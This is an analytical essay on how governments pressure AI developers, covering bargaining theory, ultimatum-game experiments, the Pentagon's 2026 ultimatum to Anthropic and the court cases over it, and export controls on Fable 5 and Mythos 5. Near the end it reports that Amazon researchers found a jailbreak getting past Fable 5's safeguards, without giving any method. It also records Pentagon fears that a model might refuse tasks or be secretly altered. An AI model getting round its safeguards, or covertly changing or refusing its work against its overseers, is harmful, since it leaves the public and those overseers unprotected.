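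Private information is the most obvious problem for a government bargaining with a developer. Suppose officials don't know whether a day's delay costs the developer $20 million or $50 million. The developer will accept up to 45 days at the lower cost but only 30 at the higher. If officials think there is a four-in-five chance that the cost is low, asking for 45 days yields 36 on average, while asking for 30 yields 30 for certain. A government that wants as many days as possible on average should then ask for 45 and accept a one-in-five risk of refusal, so a refusal need not mean that either side made a mistake. At even odds, it should ask for 30. Fearon derives the same trade-off for states, showing that under broad conditions, a state that is unsure of its opponent's costs and not too afraid of its own does best with a demand that carries some chance of war.

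Officials could ask what a delay costs, but the developer has an incentive to exaggerate. If officials cut their demand whenever a company claimed high costs, every company would claim them, and officials would learn nothing from the claim. Fearon's historical example of this problem is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

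A statement is more credible if making it falsely would harm the speaker. To be believed, states mobilise troops or stake a leader's standing at home on a promise. A developer could sign contracts that make it compensate customers for a late launch, or its chief executive could publicly promise staff never to agree to a particular term. But these moves make it harder to compromise later. Fearon warns that such signals between states can increase the risk of war as well as reduce it.

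Officials may learn more about a developer's costs by offering it a choice than by asking. They could offer a 30-day access window on ordinary terms, or a 45-day window with an extra benefit such as quicker procurement. The additional 15 days would cost the developer $300 million if its daily cost is low and $750 million if it is high. If the benefit is worth $500 million, a low-cost developer would pick the longer window and a high-cost developer the shorter one. But a government may not have a benefit that large to offer, and a developer that expects more negotiations may choose the shorter window just to hide its costs.

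The two sides can also disagree about the odds. If both people dividing the $100 are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80 and no split satisfies both. For the developer, the disagreement is likely to be over $p$. Officials may believe that a penalty would survive a court challenge, while the company's lawyers expect a judge to block it. If the lawyers put $p$ at 0.10, the developer's limit is 22.5 days, and it will refuse a 30-day request that officials thought modest. The two sides could compare legal opinions, but each would reveal how it planned to argue the case. Fearon describes the same difficulty before the war of 1904, when Japan knew that its army was better than Russia believed. Japan could not have persuaded Russia by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

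He also points out that a small state sometimes fights a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subdue. Similarly, a developer that expects a long series of demands, from its own government and from others, might refuse a first demand that it could easily meet. The compliance condition represents this motive as a high $r$, which cannot be inferred from estimates of delay costs.

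Commitment problems arise even when each side knows everything about the other. Fearon shows that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later, so a declining rival may fight now to avoid accepting a worse peace in a few years. Early access may similarly shift power toward the government. After a year of testing, a government has more experienced staff, a precedent, and a good idea of how the developer works. The developer may see that granting a mild first request would leave it unable to refuse a harsher one.

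Unlike Fearon's states, companies can go to court to enforce a contract. A written agreement could remove much of the problem by capping later demands. Executive Order 14409 does not do this, because developers cannot enforce it. Limits on use and on sharing findings would lower $g$ and $r$ if the developer believes the government will keep to them.

When stakes seem indivisible, the few possible outcomes might all fall outside the range of deals both sides would accept. Fearon doubts that this happens often, because the parties can usually add money, link the dispute to another issue or take turns. He notes that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two princes could draw lots for a throne, but the loser might not accept the result.

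This explanation seems weak for access too. An agreement can vary the number of days, the number of testers and the amount of filtering. Testers might work with the model inside the developer's own building, which is a middle option between handing over the weights and withholding them. Instead of making every release wait for the findings, an agreement could require a wait only if the testers report a severe danger within a fixed number of days.

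### How people respond to one-sided offers

Fearon assumes that each side will take any deal that beats the alternative. Many experiments suggest that people often won't. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. Both receive their shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible.

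Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the ultimatum game with 21 pairs and sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* reports that proposers offered 37% of the sum on average and that seven of the 21 offered half. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

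Later results are mostly similar. Güth and Kocher's (2013) survey, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, reports average offers of around 40 to 50%, which responders almost always accept. Acceptance rates quickly approach zero for offers below 20%. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. The overall rejection rate is low because most proposers avoid insulting offers, so it is a poor measure of how people react to them. Reactions also vary between populations. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%.

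The sums in these experiments are usually small. The median in the studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected was $10, and a responder who rejects $2 out of pride loses little. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested larger sums in Indonesia, up to three times a participant's monthly spending. Responders seemed just as willing to reject a given percentage as they were when the sum was small.

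Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). They suspected that earlier studies had produced too few low offers to show how people respond to them at high stakes, so they designed their version to encourage low offers. They ran it in Indian villages and varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000. According to the summary in *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected only one of 24 offers when the sum was about a year's income, but more than a quarter when it was about a month's income. This is probably the better test because it has the low offers that matter, but 24 decisions is a small sample.

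Time also affects how people respond to unfair offers. Güth and Kocher describe one experiment in which a compulsory cooling-off period led responders to reject fewer unfair offers, and another in which a tight time limit led them to reject more, although that effect disappeared with repetition. Officials who set a short deadline to add pressure may therefore also make an angry refusal more likely.

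In another experiment covered by the survey, participants bid for their roles, and proposers paid about twice as much as responders. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders' shares settled at around a third. In a different experiment, proposers could choose not to know what the responder would earn, and responders then accepted almost every offer. People seem to care whether the other side earned its advantage and whether it meant to treat them badly, as well as how much money they will get. A developer that spent billions on a model and a government responsible for public safety could each feel that it had earned the stronger position.

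### How far this applies to companies

An AI developer differs from a state and from a student with ten dollars at stake, so bargaining research on either may not fully apply to it. Fearon's account of private information applies best, because it needs only two parties, a breakdown that leaves both worse off, and facts that one side has reason to misstate. Fearon notes that his reasoning exactly parallels research on why people go to trial when they could settle, and a company disputing a government penalty is already close to that situation. His account of commitment applies less fully, since courts can enforce some promises between a government and a company.

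Fearon also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but a company may not act as one. He sets aside wars in which leaders benefit while others suffer. A chief executive could similarly win admiration for defying the government while shareholders lost money. Or a chief executive might want to agree but fear that key researchers would leave. Officials who estimate $c$ from the company's accounts alone will miss both motives.

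The ultimatum experiments are harder to apply, and their rejection rates can't be used as estimates of how likely a developer is to refuse. Responders who rejected an offer gave up a gift, while a developer facing a threat chooses between two losses. Most participants were also students who played anonymously and had no future dealings to consider.

Companies also decide in groups, usually with lawyers present. The closest laboratory evidence is *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game* (Bornstein and Yaniv, 1998), which compared individuals with groups of three that discussed each decision face to face. In two experiments, individual proposers demanded on average 51% and 56% of the money for themselves, while groups demanded 61% and 67%. The responding groups still rejected only one of 20 proposals, the same number as the individuals. Groups accepted all three 80–20 splits they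 received, while the one individual offered such a split rejected it. Bornstein and Yaniv suggest that discussion helps people understand the game's strategic structure. With only 20 pairs of each kind, all male students, the experiments are at best tentative evidence that boards are less likely than individuals to refuse out of pride.

The size of the stakes points the same way, since billions of dollars would make almost anyone careful, but it does so less clearly than it might seem. Andersen and colleagues varied the sum at stake relative to the player's income. When it equaled a month's income, the Indian villagers still rejected more than a quarter of offers. For a company with revenue of $36 billion a year, the invented $3 billion penalty is one month's revenue. The comparison is loose, because revenue isn't a household's income and a low offer isn't a penalty, but it suggests that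 even a penalty of billions of dollars may not be large enough to guarantee a cool decision.

These findings give officials a reason to demand less than the maximum the compliance condition allows. In the invented example with $g$ at 0.05, a 45-day window leaves the developer exactly as well off as if it had refused, which is equivalent to offering a responder nothing. A 30-day window leaves it $300 million better off. The shorter demand also allows for errors in the estimated cost of delay. If a day's delay actually costs $25 million, the developer's limit is 40 days, so it would refuse 45 days but accept 30.

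## Making a threat credible: the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

A developer that refuses a demand is betting partly on whether the government will do what it threatened. Punishing a company is costly for a government too, so it will carry out a threat only if doing so costs it less than backing down. Let $E$ be the cost of enforcing the threat, after subtracting anything the government gains by making an example of the company, and let $D$ be the cost of backing down. The threat is credible when the developer believes that

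$$E < D$$

This belief is one part of $p$, the developer's estimate of the chance that it will suffer the penalty if it refuses. If it thinks officials are 80% likely to act and the penalty has a 50% chance of surviving in court, $p$ is 0.4. Officials could raise $p$ by seeming more determined or by choosing a penalty with a firmer legal basis.

The Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic is probably the best-documented threat of this kind against an AI developer. Court records show what the Pentagon demanded, what it threatened and what it did next. The dispute was over the terms on which the military, already a customer, could use Anthropic's Claude models, not over pre-release testing.

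### Commitment, risk and audiences

Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966), the classic work on coercion, that a state trying to compel another has to make the first move, which makes its threat harder to believe. Sechser (2011) explains in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* that the state that made the threat has the "last clear chance" to avoid a conflict, so the target can wait to see whether it acts.

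Schelling's main answer was commitment, which means making it impossible or very damaging for yourself to back down. American troops in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed them, and Moscow had to assume that Washington could not then stay out of the war. An agency could commit itself more modestly by adopting a rule that ends a developer's eligibility for federal contracts on a fixed date unless the developer has signed a testing agreement. The penalty would then take effect unless officials acted to stop it.

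Some threats would be so ruinous to carry out that nobody believes them. Schelling thought a state could instead start something that neither side fully controls and let the danger grow until one side gives way. With an AI developer, the closest equivalent may be for a senior official to publicly attack its reliability, since customers and investors may then leave even if the government does nothing more.

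Fearon suggested in a 1994 article that domestic audiences are another source of commitment. Leaders who make a public threat and then back down look weak or incompetent to their voters, so a public threat is easier to believe than a private one. The effect should be strongest in democracies, where voters can remove a leader. Snyder and Borghard (2011) replied in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that leaders seldom commit themselves this way. They prefer ambiguous threats that leave room for retreat, and the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier statement.

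### The record of 210 military threats

Sechser collected 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4%.

Threats worked half the time when the challenger also mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, but in only six of 48 cases when it did not. Democracies succeeded about as often as other states (40% against 42% of attempts), which gives no support to the idea that voters make a democracy's threats more believable. More surprisingly, challengers that outspent their targets on arms succeeded less often than those that spent less (36% against 60%). Nuclear states threatening non-nuclear ones succeeded in six of 33 cases.

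These comparisons involve only two variables at a time, and Sechser warns that they are no substitute for a fuller statistical model. Strong states may demand more than weak ones would dare to, and weak states may make threats only when they have some unusual advantage. The figures show that strength is not enough, but they do not show that weakness helps.

One explanation, from *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), is that a target that gives in gains a reputation for doing so, and a strong challenger is well placed to make another demand. The target therefore has more reason to resist the first one. A challenger could offset this with a side payment or a smaller demand, but Sechser argues that military strength also makes it harder for the challenger to judge what the target needs.

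Unlike the states in this sample, companies can sue and don't face threats of invasion, so the 41% figure doesn't predict how often a developer will give in. The fear of further demands, which is part of $r$ in the compliance condition, probably applies to companies too.

### Three months of talks and a three-day deadline

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out what followed, and neither side disputed most of the facts in it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which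 weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used its models.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright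 red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies.

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on Tuesday 24 February. On Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about Anthropic's models being unsafe or insecure.

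He ended by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February (5:01 in press accounts) to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

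Amodei refused in a public statement on the Thursday. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went further, declaring that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

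More than 100 businesses quickly contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The formal notice reached the company on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

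### What the three laws allow

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never used it. It designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, which is why two courts could reach opposite results.

| Law | Main power | Limits | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Make a company accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders | Does not clearly let officials rewrite a product or its terms of use | Hegseth raised it; the Pentagon did not use it |
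| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems because an adversary might sabotage them | Does not cover other agencies or contractors' unrelated business | Lin struck down the designation |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Exclude a supplier from an agency's covered information technology purchases | Does not bar the supplier from the whole federal government | Appeals court upheld the designation; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

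Officials wrote the Defense Production Act's priority rules mainly with goods such as steel and machine parts in mind. If the Pentagon needs armour plate that a factory has promised to someone else, it can require the factory to fill its order first. Applying the rules to Claude would have been less straightforward, because they let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, or that it had no unrestricted version to sell. The government could have replied that Claude was the same product either way and that national defence came first. No court has ruled on the question.

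Another part of the Act lets the president collect information from industry. The Biden administration used it in its executive order on AI, since rescinded, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. A government that wants evaluation results would probably find this power more useful than the one Hegseth mentioned.

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress was worried that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. Before using it, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

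Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In its petition to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) quoted the Pentagon's notice, which covered all Anthropic products that met the law's definitions. The ban was "effective immediately" and would last until the secretary changed or ended it in writing. The Pentagon used the law's procedure for urgent cases, so Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand.

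### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

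Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that there was "ample support" for the section 4713 designation, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, but held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest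 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but Anthropic can still sell to other agencies and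 to defence contractors for unrelated work.

### The case each side makes

The Pentagon's main argument is that an unelected supplier should not impose its own restrictions on military operations. Congress and the courts set the limits on surveillance and weapons, and the president and his appointees command the armed forces within those limits. Hegseth called Anthropic's restrictions an attempt "to seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under fire can't wait for a company's approval.

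The Pentagon also argued that it could not trust Claude. Michael wrote in a memo of 2 March that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a battle. The evidence did not support this, because Anthropic cannot reach or change a Claude model once the Pentagon installs it, and the government stopped defending the claim in Lin's court. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. That argument is harder to dismiss, since nobody can fully inspect a large model, but it applies to every developer. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before deploying it, and that the Pentagon's record did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden bias.

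The D.C. Circuit majority made a stronger version of the argument. Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, the two sides disagreed about what the contract allowed, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse a task it was counting on. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's intentions, which the judges said they had no reason to doubt were "noble".

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have met his concern. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic argued in its rehearing petition that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign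 actors" into one that could reach any government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

The Pentagon's argument about who decides how the military uses Claude is a good reason to stop buying it, but a much weaker reason to bar a company that makes army boots from using Claude to design office chairs. The government offered no evidence in Judge Lin's court that such a broad ban was necessary for national security.

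### Why a credible threat failed

The threat to designate Anthropic was reasonably credible. Enforcing it would harm the Pentagon, which still needed Claude. Hegseth had more or less admitted this by praising Claude's capabilities, and he and Trump both allowed six months for the military to keep using it. But the phase-out also postponed much of the disruption, and the Pentagon had alternatives. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. Backing down would have caused problems too, since Hegseth had ordered the same clause into every AI contract and other vendors could have asked for exemptions.

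Anthropic refused, and the government carried out its threat. The company's leaders may have expected the courts to block the penalty, and Lin did suspend much of it within a month. They may also have thought complying would be worse than the punishment. *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes many failures of coercion between states to a mismatch between demands and threats, including demands so severe that conceding them would endanger the target. Anthropic said that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Companies often say such things in negotiations, but Anthropic also accepted the risk of losing billions of dollars.

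Sechser's account of strong challengers fits too. If Anthropic had dropped its last two restrictions under a three-day ultimatum, the Pentagon would have learned that three days of pressure was enough to make it give in. Anthropic also had reason to doubt that giving in would protect it. Lin read a later government filing as an admission that accepting on 27 February would not have spared the company, because officials would still have feared that it might secretly alter its models. If Anthropic suspected this at the time, the threat gave it little reason to agree.

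The threat to use the Defense Production Act was less believable. The Pentagon would have had to force an unwilling company to supply and support a product for uses its makers thought unsafe, under a law that no court had applied in this way. The threat also conflicted with the threat to designate Anthropic, because together they required the government to treat the same product as both a danger to national security and indispensable. Lin found that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have considered compelling Anthropic to supply the software.

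The two positions contradict each other less as bargaining than as law. An official can want a product badly, distrust the company that makes it, and tell the company to sell on the government's terms or lose the government's business. But each threat needs its own findings, and the findings for one are evidence against the other. An agency would do better to pick one penalty and prepare the case for it properly.

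Ending the contract would have been the easiest threat to carry out. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed that the government had not used the ordinary procurement channels for winding down its relationship with Anthropic. But losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, and the company had already offered to help with the transition. A wider ban put billions of dollars at risk, so it could be a stronger threat even if it was unlikely to hold up in court. That may be why officials overreached, although losing in court makes a government's next threat less believable.

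The case offers little support for the theory of audience costs. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered and will never waver" and that his decision was final. Five days later Michael was still negotiating. By mid-April White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. There is little sign that Trump or Hegseth lost support for this inconsistency, which is what Snyder and Borghard would have predicted. It did hurt the government in California, where Lin cited both the emails and the talks over Mythos as evidence that the government's fear of Anthropic was not genuine.

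### Setting a deadline

Schelling thought that a threat meant to compel action must have a deadline, because otherwise the target can always put off complying. Sechser found that explicit deadlines are rare, since leaders like to keep their options open. A government that sets a deadline has to decide how long to allow, how public to make the threat, and how to let the developer agree without embarrassment.

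Anthropic had only three days to decide whether to give up two of its founding commitments, and tight time limits may make people more willing to reject an offer they think is unfair. The Pentagon also had too little time. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, but Michael's memo, the only analysis behind it, is dated 2 March. The government later conceded that it had made procedural errors under section 3252, and Lin found that they were not harmless. The D.C. Circuit did accept immediate action on urgent national security grounds, but an agency can't count on every court to do so.

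Completing the legal findings before choosing the date makes more sense, and it also makes the threat more credible. In Sechser's data, threats worked far more often when the challenger had mobilised troops, which costs money whether or not the challenger acts. A finished legal determination and a signed contract with a replacement supplier are similar commitments on a smaller scale. A bluffing agency would be less likely to pay for either, and an agency that has both can show them to the developer.

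A government that sets a deadline should wait until it passes and then act. Failing to act weakens its next threat, while acting early, as Trump did, gives up the last hours in which the target might change its mind. Acting early probably made no difference here, because Amodei had already refused, but another developer might now expect to be penalized before the deadline.

Publicity makes it harder for both sides to back down. Hegseth delivered the ultimatum in a meeting, but the press had been covering the dispute for weeks, and Amodei answered in public two days later. Accepting on the Friday would then have meant reversing himself within a day, in front of his staff and customers. Angry public statements also create legal risk for the government. Trump called Anthropic's employees "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and Lin quoted both posts as evidence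 of retaliation. A private letter that named the clause, the penalty and the date would have put pressure on Anthropic while giving its lawyers less evidence of retaliation.

The demand also left Anthropic little it could describe as a reasonable compromise. The two sides might have found one, since Michael thought they were close on 4 March. For example, the contract could have allowed all lawful uses but delayed autonomous weapons until Claude passed tests that both sides had agreed on. Any compromise has to suit the particular company. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a message to his staff as "safety theater".

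A company could accept a demand for pre-deployment testing with less embarrassment than Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's demand. Developers already say that outside testing is good practice, so a company that gives in can announce the agreement as part of its own safety programme. Officials who care more about getting access than getting credit should let the company present it that way.

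## Escalating to an order: the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, less than four months after the Pentagon's ultimatum, the Commerce Department put much more direct pressure on Anthropic by ordering it to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it first obtained a licence. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night. It had released them three days earlier, so the order was not a demand for pre-deployment access. The case is still relevant because it shows what happened when a government acted instead of threatening, and because Anthropic promised earlier government testing as the dispute ended.

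### Five steps from request to penalty

A government can press a developer in roughly five steps: ask privately, criticise the developer in public, threaten a penalty, issue a binding order, and punish disobedience.

| Step | What the developer learns | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Private request | What officials want, and perhaps how much they know | Easy, because officials can drop the subject without anyone noticing |
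| Public pressure | That officials will spend political effort on the matter | Harder, because both sides now have an audience |
| Conditional threat | Which penalty officials have in mind, and often which law they would use | Hard, because dropping it makes the next threat less believable |
| Order | That officials accept the costs of acting, and how they read the law | Easy on paper, but customers have already lost the service |
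| Penalty | How much punishment the courts will allow | Hardest, because a conviction can't be negotiated away |

These steps also show officials roughly how much pressure a developer will resist, for example when it refuses a private request but starts negotiating once they mention a licence. Skipping steps saves time, which may matter a great deal if people are in danger, but officials then don't find out what a milder step would have achieved.

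### Harm that lasts until the two sides agree

A government that makes a conditional threat has not yet imposed the harm, but with an order it can impose the harm first and offer to end it in return for agreement. Schelling thought compellence often has to work this way, with the punishment continuing until the target acts.

This changes the developer's calculation, because it no longer has to guess whether officials will carry out the threat. It has to guess how long the harm will last. Let $h$ be its loss per day, $n$ the number of further days it expects the order to last if it holds out, and $m$ the number if it agrees. With $c$, $r$ and $b$ as before (the cost of complying, the expected loss from leaks and later demands, and the benefit of taking part), it does at least as well by agreeing when

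$$c + r - b \leq (n - m)h$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an order costs a developer $30 million a day. The developer expects a court to lift the order after 60 days if it doesn't reach an agreement with the government, and officials to lift it five days after an agreement if it does. Agreeing now would save the developer 55 days of losses, so the government's leverage is $1.65 billion. Money the developer has already lost doesn't count, since agreeing won't bring it back. As with a threat, the leverage disappears if the developer expects the same harm either way, so officials using such an order need to explain what would end it.

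The government also loses something each day, because customers complain, allies protest and lawyers prepare their cases. Each side has to estimate how long the other can hold out.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

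Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable 5 do some software security work that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on Thursday during a scheduled White House call about another matter. Officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

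*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article, describes how officials first spent a day privately trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Officials said that when they first tried to reach Dario Amodei on Friday, they heard he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request. In three calls that followed, he argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than one that disabled the safeguards altogether.

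Officials gave Anthropic the 90-minute deadline, the best-known detail of the dispute, by phone before they sent the order. A New York Times report, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), says officials called at 1:15 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Axios puts the call at 1 p.m. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed for obeying the written order, but both news accounts contradict this. By either news account's timing, the deadline had passed more than two and a half hours before the letter arrived. Neither account makes clear whether the callers named export controls as the penalty. If they did not, Anthropic had little basis for judging how serious the deadline was.

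The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before the company could make either model available in any other country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick warned of prompt criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. The licence requirement would last "until further notice" and also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. The New York Times reported that it covered green card holders, but the export rules do not count them as foreign persons.

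Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to cut off everyone. It had done so by about 10 p.m.

Public pressure came last, although it could have been the second step. On Saturday, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, blamed Amodei on X for refusing to fix the problem, and Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic "forever". The shutdown had already happened, so the attacks did not help obtain it, and Hegseth's comment made it easier to suspect a grudge.

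### The security case for acting quickly

The government's argument starts from Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5, which the company says finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from anyone with a Fable 5 account. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had acknowledged at launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible and that someone would probably find a way to bypass them broadly.

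Officials who heard of a bypass on Thursday could not be sure by Friday that no worse one existed. Bessent had been leading the response to Mythos largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. A successful attack on a large bank could do irreversible damage, while officials could restore a model they had shut down by mistake. If they saw even a small chance of such an attack, it was reasonable to want the model offline while they examined the evidence.

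Officials also had reasons to worry about foreign access. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the company later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that Chinese users might have tried to copy the model through distillation, or training another model on its answers.

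The fear of Chinese access fits an export control much better than the Amazon report does, since a bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. It probably best explains why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5.

The administration could also say that it had tried persuasion. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports an account in which officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he declined. A person briefed on Amodei's calls disputed this, saying Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

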